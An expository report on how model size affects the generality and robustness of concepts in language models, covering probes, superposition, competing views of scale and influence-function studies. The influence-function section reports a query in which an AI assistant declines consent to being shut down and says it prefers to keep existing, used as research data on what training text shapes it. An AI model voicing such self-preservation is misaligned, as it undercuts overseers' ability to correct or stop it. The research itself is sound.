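# Model size and the robustness of concepts in large language models, including out-of-context generalisation

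## The claim about scale and the terms needed to test it

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers disagree about the claim that larger models hold concepts in a more general and more robust form, and apply what they absorbed from training documents more widely in new settings. One way to test this claim is to examine the numbers inside a model while it processes text. The other is to observe what a model does with a fact from its training documents when the prompt doesn't repeat it.

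*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) reports a simple version of the behavioural test. The researchers invented seven chatbots and wrote a description of each. One, Pangolin, replies to every question in German. The researchers then trained existing models further on these descriptions, each reworded in 300 ways, but included no examples of Pangolin's replies. Finally, they prompted the models to answer as Pangolin and asked an ordinary question in English. The prompt contained neither the description nor the word "German".

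A model that had only memorised the description as a string of words could complete "Pangolin replies in" correctly and still answer the question in English. To answer in German, it has to connect the name to the language, and the English word for the language to the ability to write it. A German answer is therefore some evidence that the model uses the same concept of German to talk about the language and to write in it, though it is unclear how strong. Berglund and colleagues point out that their models could already respond in German before the experiment, so a correct reply shows a new link to an existing skill rather than a new skill.

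Berglund and colleagues expect models to build more detailed internal models of the world as they scale, including companies, their products and how those products behave. One plausible mechanism is that a small network gets most of its predictive success from common word sequences, while a network with more capacity can cut its errors further by storing facts about what the sequences describe. A single fact about Pangolin, for example, helps to predict hundreds of differently worded sentences. The larger models in the experiment did score higher, but the smaller ones were also worse at the same tasks when the description was in the prompt, so behaviour alone cannot confirm this conjecture about training.

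### Parameters, activations and directions

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is how many it has. Training tokens are the words and word fragments a model is trained on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, mention an experiment with three models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens, or about 80 tokens per parameter. Scale covers parameters, tokens and compute, which is the amount of arithmetic in the training run. Developers often increase all three together, so a comparison between a small and a large model may also be a comparison between two amounts of data. A size ladder, a set of models from one family that differ mainly in parameter count, reduces that problem. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller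 dataset, as Berglund and colleagues did with their descriptions.

A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, while its activations change with every input. The model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. The list after a given layer is called the activation vector, written h. The space of all possible activation vectors is the activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the list.

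These vectors should contain some trace of what the text is about. Barez and colleagues define a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different contexts. By this definition, "financial institution" is a concept, but the word "bank" is not, because it can mean a lender or the side of a river. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so most researchers look for concepts in directions in activation space rather than in single neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to one such direction, and the further an activation vector extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, for which a layer's activation vector would extend far along the directions for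 tallness, pyramids and peaks.

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to represent concepts as directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified mathematical model of next-token prediction to show that the training objective and the usual training algorithm together favour linear representations of concepts. Experiments on Meta's language model LLaMA-2 confirmed some of the theory's predictions. However, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mathematics covers only the last layer, whereas experiments keep finding the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. There is no settled explanation for this difference.

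The hypothesis also has stronger and weaker versions. The strongest, that every concept is a direction, is false because language models represent the days of the week in a circle, which takes at least two dimensions. The weakest, that at least some concepts are directions, is so modest that hardly any result could refute it. Lee and colleagues propose to state each claim for a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. The choice of concept made a large difference in a study of a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Researchers who tried to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white stone got 62 to 75 per cent right. When they tested for "my stone" or "your stone" instead, they got 99 per cent right. The activations had contained the information, but the first test described it differently from the way the model represented it. A study that finds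 a concept in a large model but not in a small one could have missed it in the small one for the same reason.

### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to read off whether a concept is present. The standard form for a yes-or-no concept is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as a probability. Training sets w and b. The model itself does not change.

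In a toy model with three numbers per activation vector, a probe for "this text is in German" might have w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b = −0.5. A German sentence produces h = (2, −1, 0.5), so w·h = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Adding b gives 1.0, and p is about 0.73. An English sentence produces h = (0.5, 1, 1), so w·h + b = 0.75 + 0.5 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.25, and p is about 0.22. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies both sentences correctly.

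A steering vector changes an activation rather than reading it. Researchers often build one by taking the average activation of texts that show a concept and subtracting the average activation of texts that do not. In the toy model, with one sentence in each language, the steering vector for German is (2, −1, 0.5) − (0.5, 1, 1) = (1.5, −2, −0.5). Adding it to the English activation should tilt the output towards German, if the model uses that direction. When adding a steering vector reliably changes behaviour, as it does for the tendency to refuse requests, Barez and colleagues count this as evidence that the representation has a causal influence. They also note that a vector that works on one kind of text may fail on another.

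In the toy model, the probe's weights and the steering vector are about 70 degrees apart, although people loosely call both "the German direction". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why the two should not be expected to coincide. If the toy model is rewritten so that the first number in every activation is ten times larger and the next layer cancels the change, the outputs stay the same. But the first entry of the steering vector grows from 1.5 to 15, while the probe's first weight has to shrink from 1.5 to 0.15. The probe's weights and the steering vector are different mathematical objects, even though they are lists of the same length, and a result about one does not carry over to the other without further argument.

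### Present, general and robust

Much of the dispute about model size depends on three properties that are easy to confuse. A concept is present in a model's activations if a probe can decode it. Its representation is general if it stays the same across wordings, formats, languages and topics. The representation is robust if it keeps its meaning and effect when someone perturbs the input or when the data distribution shifts.

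Presence is the weakest of these, but establishing it still takes some care. A probe is itself trained, so its accuracy may come mostly from its own learning rather than from the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels for comparison. If the probe scores 95 per cent on the real task and 90 per cent on the arbitrary one, we have learned very little about the model.

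A probe may also pick up surface words that happen to occur with the concept. *Structured but Silent* (2026) checks for this by using 220 deliberately misleading queries to test probes that classify what a query requires of the model along three dimensions. Probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, got all three dimensions right for 60 per cent of the queries, compared with 36 to 39 per cent for classifiers that saw only the text. So the activations carried information beyond the surface cues that those classifiers could use. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information.

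High accuracy does not establish generality either. A model might mark true English statements along the first coordinate of its activations and true French ones along the second. A probe with positive weights on both coordinates could then sort both languages perfectly, even though the model had no common representation of truth. Detecting this requires training the probe on English alone and testing it on French, where it would do no better than chance. An early result in the field also weakened on wider testing. Older systems that assign one vector to each word seemed to capture relations as fixed offsets, so that the step from "king" to "queen" matched the step from "man" to "woman". One of them, GloVe, solved 75 per cent of such analogies on one test, but Lee and colleagues report that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent on a larger one.

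A concept can be almost perfectly decodable on clean text but not robust, becoming much less decodable after trivial changes. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, measured how well activations separate true statements from false ones. They used the AUC, the probability that a random true statement ranks above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Llama 3.1 8B reached at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but its score fell when the researchers added typos, scrambled the word order or translated the statements. It fell further the less the altered statements resembled ordinary training text.

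A probe that fails on new data may have learned a direction that only worked on the old data. Haller and colleagues trained fresh probes on the altered statements, and these did worse too, which suggests that the model's representations of true and false statements had moved closer together. Studies of model size need to distinguish these two kinds of failure, since a larger model might improve on one and not the other.

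A representation can also change its meaning while remaining decodable. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe for factual answers on general yes-or-no questions, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters. The probe also worked on questions that were not used to fit it. They then gave the model a conversation about whether it was conscious. Answers to basic science questions kept their place along the probe's direction, but factual and non-factual answers on the topic of the conversation swapped sides. The model may have taken on a role, with the direction tracking what was true within that role. Even so, anyone using the probe as a fixed measure of truth would have mistaken factual answers on that topic for non-factual ones, and vice versa.

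### Using training knowledge out of context

The Pangolin experiment tests what a model can do with the information that its activations show it holds. Success is an example of out-of-context generalisation, which means applying knowledge from training documents in a new setting when those documents are not in the prompt. In-context learning instead uses information or examples in the prompt. If the prompt says that Pangolin speaks German, a German reply is in-context learning and requires no memory of any document about Pangolin.

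Berglund and colleagues define out-of-context reasoning in terms of a prompt and a training document whose connection takes real understanding to see. The model reasons out of context if the document influences its answer. The definition also excludes cases where the model repeats a training example that matches the prompt word for word. It requires that the model would not have given the same answer without the document, which is hard to check. Using invented chatbots helps, because no earlier text can have described them.

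Owain Evans, a co-author of that study, now uses a definition that emphasises reasoning. In Evans (2026), *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, the term applies when a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and the reasoning does not appear in the context window, the text the model has before it. His example is asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" without first writing down 1989 has presumably combined two facts internally. This definition is narrower than out-of-context generalisation because it excludes merely recalling a trained fact in a new setting. It is also wider in one respect, because it includes arithmetic done without written steps, where the prompt contains all the numbers and no particular training document is involved. Evans concedes that it is often unclear whether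 a model reasoned or remembered, and recommends questions whose answers it is unlikely to have memorised.

### Where the question stood in 2024

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) surveyed what researchers did not yet understand about these systems. It found that most studies of scale tracked benchmark scores, and far fewer examined how the representations behind those scores changed. It left three questions open.

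Anwar and colleagues asked whether the share of universal representations, those that separately trained networks have in common, rises with scale. The strongest form of universality already looked false, since networks with the same architecture and the same order of training data had learned different representations. Some features did recur across networks, but nobody knew whether they made up a larger share of large models than of small ones. Anwar and colleagues also asked whether representations become more or less like human ones as models grow. Larger models behaved more like people in some experiments, but the likeness tended to break down in edge cases.

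The remaining question was whether representations become more linear as models grow. They noted that the field's favourite example of linearity does not work cleanly, because the word vector closest to "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is "king" itself, and "queen" comes second. The question also matters for methods, because linear probes and steering vectors work best where concepts are directions. If larger models are more linear, a probe will score higher on them even when their concepts are no more general than a small model's.

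## Three views of what larger size does to concepts

Researchers agree that larger models make fewer errors when they predict text, but disagree about how the extra parameters reduce those errors. The abstraction view is that larger size by itself gives models more general and more robust concepts. The surface-form view is that concepts stay tied to particular wordings and contexts even in large models, and that part of the reported gain comes from the measures used. The training-data view is that how well concepts generalise depends mainly on what the training texts contain and how they present it, and only secondarily on size. The three labels are this report's own, and many researchers hold parts of more than one view.

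### The abstraction view

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for the abstraction view. It proposes that as neural networks grow, they come to represent things in the same way, even when trained on different data for different purposes, because all the data reflect the same world. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. The hypothesis is about similarity between models, but it also bears on how general the representations within a single model are. If a model represents the event a sentence describes rather than the sentence itself, its representations of an English and a French report of the same event should be nearly identical.

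They argue that fewer representations remain adequate as the number of tasks grows, because any representation good enough for a hundred tasks is also good enough for ten of them, but the reverse need not hold. Predicting the next token involves a great many tasks, since completing a text may take arithmetic, translation or a knowledge of chess. Huh and colleagues also claim that the few remaining representations generalise better, but the number of tasks alone doesn't establish this. For example, a network with one mechanism for truth in English and another for truth in French would pass every test in both languages.

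A larger network has more capacity, meaning it can compute more functions. If one representation is best for predicting text, small networks may be unable to compute it and may settle on different compromises. Larger networks are more likely to get close to it, and so to have similar representations. This assumes that there is enough data to single out the best representation and that training can find it.

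Extra capacity could also do harm, because a network with billions of parameters can fit the same data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues reply that deep networks are biased towards simple fits and that this bias strengthens with size. Developers often add to the bias by penalising large parameters during training, but networks seem to have it even without such penalties. One mechanism for truth in every language is presumably simpler than a separate mechanism for each. The abstraction view depends most on this argument, since without the bias a large network could handle all its tasks with a collection of separate mechanisms.

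For an idealised world, Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation would look like. They consider a network that learns to tell observations that occur close together from observations drawn at random. At the optimum, the dot product of the vectors for two observations a and b equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. If snow and gloves turn up together ten times as often as chance would have it, the value is log 10, or about 2.3. Photographs and sentences that record the same events share these co-occurrences, so networks trained on either should arrive at the same similarities. The derivation only holds if every observation preserves all the information in the event. Huh and colleagues concede that real observations don't, and ask how an image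 could convey a belief in free speech.

### Superposition and interference

A separate argument for the abstraction view concerns how much room a model has to represent concepts. A language model probably has to represent far more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) shows how this can work, using a small artificial network that stores more features than it has dimensions. (A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, so here it means much the same as a concept.) The network does this by letting the features' directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This overlap causes interference, which means that a reading of one feature also picks up a little of the others.

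How much they pick up depends on the model's width, which is its number of dimensions d. The squares of a unit vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and in a random unit vector every coordinate has the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors also averages 1/d, because one of the vectors can be taken as a coordinate axis. Their typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d, which is 0.031 at d = 1,024 and 0.011 at d = 8,192.

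These small overlaps add up. If 50 other features are active at strength 1, the noise on any one reading is about √(50/d), or 0.22 in the narrower model and 0.08 in the wider one. If the next layer ignores every reading below 0.3 and the noise is normally distributed, about 9 per cent of the inactive features would still exceed that threshold in the narrower model, against fewer than one in 10,000 in the wider one. The same concepts are therefore much easier to tell apart in the wider model, and a small disturbance is less likely to turn one into another.

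Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used this geometry to explain why larger models predict better. They trained toy networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Some networks stored only the most common features, and their error depended on how often the missing features occurred. Others stored all the features in superposition, and their error fell roughly in proportion to 1/d across a wide range of feature frequencies, as squared overlaps do. Liu and his co-authors then examined four families of open language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the prediction error that depends on size fell as d to the power −0.91, close to the −1 of the toy networks.

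The match is impressive for such a crude model, which treats each token as a feature and leaves out the layers that do most of the processing. Reducing interference by adding width also requires many more parameters. Liu and colleagues infer from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, that the parameter count grows as roughly the 2.5th power of width. At that rate, going from 1,024 to 8,192 dimensions multiplies the number of parameters by about 180.

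Width may also determine which concepts a model has at all. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found that narrow toy networks leave out some features completely. Dropping a feature adds a fixed error, whereas storing it causes interference, which shrinks as the network widens. Above a critical width, the network has less error if it stores every feature. For n features with E of them active at a time, the critical width grows as E log(n/E), which for 10,000 features and 50 active ones is about 265, up to a constant factor. When some features are more common than others, the rare ones are the last to get a direction. If language models behave the same way, a larger model should have concepts that a smaller one lacks, and most of these should be rare.

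None of this makes any concept more general. The toy networks start with their features already defined, so they cannot show whether a model would learn one representation of truth or a separate one for each language. A model with separate directions for true English and true French statements would also benefit from extra width, which would give it more room to keep both.

The gain in robustness may not extend to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause an error. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, vulnerability to these examples more than tripled as superposition set in, and it tracked the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that in toy networks, changing either the amount of superposition or the robustness changes the other. A larger model that gains features as fast as it gains dimensions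 could therefore have less interference on ordinary text but still be as easy to fool with adversarial examples as a smaller one.

### Compression in larger models

In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to turn sentences into formal statements of their meaning or into database queries. The networks had 64, 128 or 256 dimensions and had to work out their own features from the sentences. Conklin and Smith divided the range of each dimension into equal bins and measured how evenly the activations spread over them. The spread was less even in the larger networks, so each dimension carried less information and was more compressed.

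This seems odd at first, because a network with more room has less need to economise. Conklin and Smith explain it by comparison with Morse code. Using a different signal for each of the 26 letters keeps messages short, but on a noisy wire the receiver will often mistake one signal for another. Morse code makes messages longer, but the receiver only has to tell a dot from a dash. A larger network has more dimensions, which correspond to a longer message, so it can use fewer distinct values in each and tolerate more noise.

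The larger networks also did better on both tasks. They represented individual words and parts of speech less distinctly than smaller networks did, but pairs of neighbouring words more distinctly. They also represented a word more cleanly within a given context but less uniformly across contexts. This could mean that larger networks represent meaning more finely or that they have learned more special cases, so the findings are ambiguous about whether their concepts are more general.

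*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) later applied a similar approach to full-sized language models rather than tiny networks with at most 256 dimensions. It reports that models below seven billion parameters struggle to compress late in training, where compressing means discarding information about the input that doesn't help to predict the output. This information may well include incidental details of wording, and a model that drops them should recognise the same idea in more forms.

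### The surface-form view

A larger network can use its extra capacity to store more special cases as well as better abstractions. For example, a network might learn one rule for adding pencils and another for adding chickens. With room for more such rules, it would make fewer mistakes, and users would find it hard to tell apart from a network that had learned addition.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) turned this worry into the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network splits a single concept into disconnected pieces and uses each in a different context. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture might also change the leaves in the background. The ideal is a unified, factored representation,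 which holds each concept once and keeps it separate from the rest. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the usual way of training networks towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured and entangled representations, and that larger scale may not fix this.

Their main experiment compares two networks that draw the same skull. The original network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked from 15 at a time. A small network produced each image by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. Kumar and colleagues copied the original network's layout, gave the copy random parameters and trained it by gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The copy learned to draw a practically identical skull.

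The networks had little in common inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and lasted through the later ones, and changing a single parameter could make the skull wink or open its mouth. The trained network had 12 layers of irregular patterns and became symmetrical only at the output, and changing any one parameter distorted the picture. Concepts often lie along directions rather than in single neurons, so looking at neurons one by one might have missed structure in the trained network. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tried other coordinates and random directions, but the network still looked disordered. They think the order of learning matters most. The breeders found symmetry long before they found the skull, and every later image inherited it.

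The experiment proves that a network can behave flawlessly and still have a poor representation. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because each of these networks learned a single image and so had only one instance of symmetry to learn from, while a language model is trained on addition in countless contexts. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on enough different skulls might come to represent symmetry only once, a change they call "holistic unification", but they did not test this.

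Kumar and colleagues' evidence on language models themselves is largely behavioural, and the models are old. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten animals. GPT-4 got both right. They allow that GPT-4 may have acquired a single concept of addition, or may just have covered more cases. They also cite other researchers' work on internal mechanisms, including a finding that Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by making a rough estimate. But an estimation method that works for any pair of numbers is itself fairly general, so this example doesn't settle much.

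If a network can give correct answers with either kind of representation, researchers can distinguish the two only by testing it on unfamiliar inputs or examining its internals. Kumar and colleagues expect fractures to last longest where training data are sparse, which makes their hypothesis at least partly testable.

The surface-form view also includes a doubt about measures, which may favour larger models. A linear probe on d-dimensional activations can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to d + 1 examples, barring special arrangements such as three examples on one line. With 5,000 training statements, a probe on a model 8,192 dimensions wide can therefore reach a perfect score on meaningless labels, while a probe on a model 1,024 wide almost certainly cannot. Testing on fresh statements removes this advantage. Measuring agreement between models needs a different correction, because larger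 activation spaces also leave more room for accidental agreement. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) takes this objection from recent work by Gröger and colleagues.

Landau and Keren also raise a philosophical objection, which would hold even if all the agreement were real. Some internal state might respond to dogs and also to horses in poor light. It could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent anything that looks roughly like a dog. Even if two models shared this state exactly, their similarity would not show which concept they had. Landau and Keren think that answering this requires finding out how the rest of the network uses the state, which a similarity score does not measure.

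### The training-data view

Supporters of the training-data view argue that gradient descent stores a fact in the form in which the text presents it. Suppose the training data contain a single sentence about the invented chatbot Pangolin, "Pangolin replies in German". Training reduces the model's error in predicting each word of the sentence from the words before it. That error can vanish without the model being able to answer as Pangolin, or to name Pangolin when asked which chatbot speaks German. The model will do these things only if training happens to change parts of the network that it also uses for those tasks.

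Suppose that the data describe Pangolin in many different ways. Some sentences mention German before Pangolin, some quote a disappointed English customer, and some never use the word "replies". Every sentence reinforces the link between Pangolin and the concept of German, whereas each sequence of words is reinforced only once.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, provide the mathematics for this step, although they developed it to study repetition in training data. The gradient of a text is the list of numbers that tells training how to change each parameter. They split it into three parts:

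g = μ + δ + ξ

Here μ is common to all texts, δ is common to all texts with the same meaning, and ξ is specific to the wording. They assume that the ξ of different wordings point in unrelated directions. Over n wordings, the meaning parts then add up to n times δ, while the wording parts partly cancel and their sum is only about √n times as long as a single ξ. Berglund and colleagues used 300 wordings for each chatbot description, which would increase the ratio of meaning to wording by a factor of √300, or about 17. Repeating the same sentence 300 times would not change the ratio, because ξ is the same every time.

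The formula can also account for model size. Let ρ be the share of the gradient's squared length, after subtracting μ, that comes from meaning. After n wordings, the squared length of the meaning part is nρ/(1 − ρ) times that of the wording part. The two are equal after nine wordings if ρ = 0.1, and after one if ρ = 0.5. Kazdan and colleagues found signs that ρ increases with capability. In weak models, the gradients for a text and its translation were no more alike than those for two unrelated English texts, but in stronger models they were clearly more alike.

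A larger model can therefore make up for some missing variety, so the dispute with the abstraction view becomes about how much ρ rises with size compared with how much n varies between datasets. The calculation is also a best case for variety. Real rewordings tend to share phrases, so their ξ overlap, and the gradients change during training.

Variety in the training data also makes shortcuts less reliable. If a certain word always plays the same role, a network can learn the word and ignore the role. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) tests this idea in networks of one fixed size by varying the number of examples, the vocabulary, the number of rules and how consistently each word keeps to one role. The researchers expected more diverse data to make shortcuts less useful and so favour solutions based on the relations between words.

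This is also a reply to the capacity argument of Huh and colleagues, since a network may be large enough for the general solution and still not find it. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes a one-layer transformer that found such a solution when its training data were diverse but not otherwise, though extra capacity helped somewhat. The argument from the number of tasks, by contrast, fits the training-data view well, because more tasks narrow the choice of representations at any size. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) treats the diversity of tasks as the key cause of convergence. Huh and colleagues would partly agree, since their own hypothesis lists diverse data and tasks alongside model size.

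### Where the predictions differ

Larger models could score higher on ordinary tests under all three views, so such scores cannot show which view is right. The table lists the results we would expect under each view for questions that better distinguish them. Some entries are extrapolations. For example, Huh and colleagues made no prediction about reversing facts. The question about training documents relies on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if developers added or removed a given training text.

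| Question | Abstraction view | Surface-form view | Training-data view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which training documents influence an answer most? | In larger models, documents that share its meaning but not its wording | Documents that share its wording, at every size | Depends on which documents cover the topic, and in how many forms |
| Do representations become more alike, and more human, with size? | Yes, as models approach the same best solution | Much less so after a correction for chance agreement | Mainly among models with similarly diverse training data |
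| Does a concept keep one representation across formats and languages? | Increasingly, with size | Separate versions persist behind correct answers | Where training texts connect the formats or languages |
| Do probes and steering vectors hold on new data? | Better in larger models | Often not, even when they work well on familiar data | Where the new data resemble well-covered training data |
| Do models act on descriptions from training? | Larger models do so after fewer wordings | Mainly when the prompt resembles the description | Mainly after many varied wordings |
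| Do models infer unstated rules and traits? | Larger models find the rule behind the examples | Models copy the examples and fail further afield | When the examples rule out narrower explanations |
| Can models chain and reverse trained facts? | Increasingly, with size | Rarely, except where they have memorised the answer | When training texts use the facts in chains and in both orders |
| Does size or training data matter more? | Size still helps a great deal with the data held fixed | Size helps least on inputs unlike the training data | Changing the data at a fixed size has the larger effect |

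## Whether larger models draw on training documents more abstractly

If a small model's answers depended mostly on training documents with the same words, and a large model's on documents with the same meaning, that would support the view that larger models draw on training documents more abstractly. The direct way to test whether an answer depends on a document is to remove the document, retrain the model and check whether the answer has become less likely. This is impractical with millions of documents, since each removal requires another full training run. Influence functions, a statistical technique from the 1970s, estimate the effect of removing a document from a single trained model.

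### How influence functions work

The loss is the model's prediction error on a text, and its gradient lists how quickly that error changes with each parameter. If training gives one document slightly more weight, the parameters shift to reduce the loss on that document until shifting further would raise the loss on the other training texts too much. How quickly that loss rises depends on how sharply the total training loss curves, which is described by the Hessian, H, a matrix with an entry for every pair of parameters. For a small extra weight, the parameters change in proportion to −H⁻¹∇L(document), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss.

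The remaining step is to work out what this change does to an answer. The query loss is the model's error on the answer, given its prompt. Multiplying its gradient by the change in the parameters gives the change in the query loss, and reversing the sign gives

influence = ∇L(query) · H⁻¹ ∇L(document)

A positive influence means that adding the document would make the answer more likely. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the method up to large language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. On their scale, an influence of 1 means that one more copy of the document would raise the answer's log-probability by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7.

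A toy model with two parameters shows why the Hessian matters. The loss curves steeply along the first parameter and gently along the second, so H has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The query's gradient is (1, 1), document A's is (4, 0) and document B's is (2, 1). Without the Hessian, A scores 4 and B scores 3, but with it A scores 4/4 = 1 and B scores 2/4 + 1/0.5 = 2.5. Document A affects only the first parameter, which the other training texts tightly constrain, so adding A would change little.

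For a model with 52 billion parameters, the Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store or invert. It may also have no inverse, and because developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Grosse and colleagues therefore used a related matrix that never has negative curvature and added a small constant to its diagonal. The resulting score estimates something slightly different, the effect of adding a document while the model's parameters and outputs stay close to what they were, so it could miss any larger reorganisation that the document would help cause during training.

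Even the substitute matrix is too large to invert directly, so they approximated it using EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and ignores the curvature between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its block of the matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates this block using two matrices of a million entries each. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Inverting these two matrices is enough to invert the approximated block. EK-FAC then corrects the approximation by measuring the curvature again along each direction the two matrices define.

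On the smallest language model, EK-FAC came about as close to the modified target as LiSSA, an older and much slower method, and closer than scores computed without a Hessian. Nobody can check the scores against full retraining at this size. Scoring every document would also have taken as much computation as the original training, so the researchers scanned a sample of at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each.

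### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues compared four research models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In one query, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about an Israeli government that had no right "to continue existing", and another was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew cannot stay. The next described a man dying of thirst in a desert. These two passages had few words in common with the query but shared its theme of wanting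 to go on living.

Other queries gave similar results. When the assistant wrote a spoof about Justin Bieber as prime minister of Canada, the smallest model's top 50 passages all contained keywords from the spoof, such as the name of the rock band Nickelback. The largest model's top 50 included political satire, fake news and parodies of public figures. For a sum about selling clips to friends, the example passage for the smallest model described a legal dispute over clips in a lift shaft, and the one for the largest model calculated the average number of friends in a group. Another query was a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, with single letters as variable names. The smallest model's top passage just repeated those letters, while one of the largest model's was a binary search in another programming language.

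The difference did not appear in every case. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer. For famous quotations, the top 100 passages were near-identical copies of the quotation at every model size, so large models also depend on exact wording when they have memorised a text.

This comparison is qualitative and rests on a few queries that the researchers chose. They judged how abstract the passages were by reading them. For the sum and the binary search, they showed the largest model's second and third passages rather than its first. They also set aside passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. It is unclear whether the influence of such passages was an error of the method or a real effect of shared words.

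The scores suggest that the difference may partly reflect which words the small model still predicts badly, rather than how it represents parody. In the Bieber example, the small model's passage, about Nickelback's Grammy nomination, had an influence of 2.57. Taken literally, adding it once would make the spoof 13 times as likely. The large model's passage scored 0.096, which would make the spoof about 10 per cent more likely. A large model may already predict the band's name well in a text about Canada, so it would learn little from another mention. All the assistant's answers also came from a larger model than any of the four, and they may have been especially unlikely for the smallest.

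A test with translations is harder to explain in this way. For each model, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and for a simple factual query about water. They then measured how much the same passages influenced Korean and Turkish translations of the queries. The influence was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. Shared words can hardly account for this, since an English passage and a Korean answer have almost none. However, larger models may just be better at Korean and Turkish, and the test used only two queries. The result fits with the cross-language features researchers have found inside models.

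EK-FAC handles the layers separately, so it can also show where in the network the influence arises. Averaged over 50 queries, the influence was spread evenly across the layers of the largest model. But when the researchers counted only the middle third of the layers, the top passages were more abstractly related to the query. For the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top passages for the lower and upper thirds both contained the name of the index. The top passage for the middle third discussed the trade deficit, consumer confidence and personal spending without mentioning the index. The smallest model had a roughly similar but less consistent division between layers, so the division doesn't seem to require a large model.

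### A limit in the order of words

One finding counts against the abstraction view. The researchers invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured how much various sentences would influence a model's ability to complete it with the name. Rewordings had a strong influence as long as the name came last. When the name came first, as in "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", the influence fell sharply. Deleting the part about the presidency did not change the remaining influence, so that influence came from the name alone.

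Translation showed the same pattern. Passages with English followed by Mandarin influenced a translation from English into Mandarin, but reversing the order usually cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. This held across model sizes, although the order should matter less to larger models if they store each fact in a form independent of its wording.

Grosse and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which a model starts processing the words it has read in its lower layers, but forms its detailed prediction of the next word in its upper layers. Training on a sentence that begins with Pfaff's name would therefore change how the lower layers process the name, but not how the upper layers produce it. They caution that influence functions describe only small changes around the finished model, and that full training might still connect the two orders. Behavioural tests have found a similar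 failure, known as the reversal curse, in models that did go through further training.

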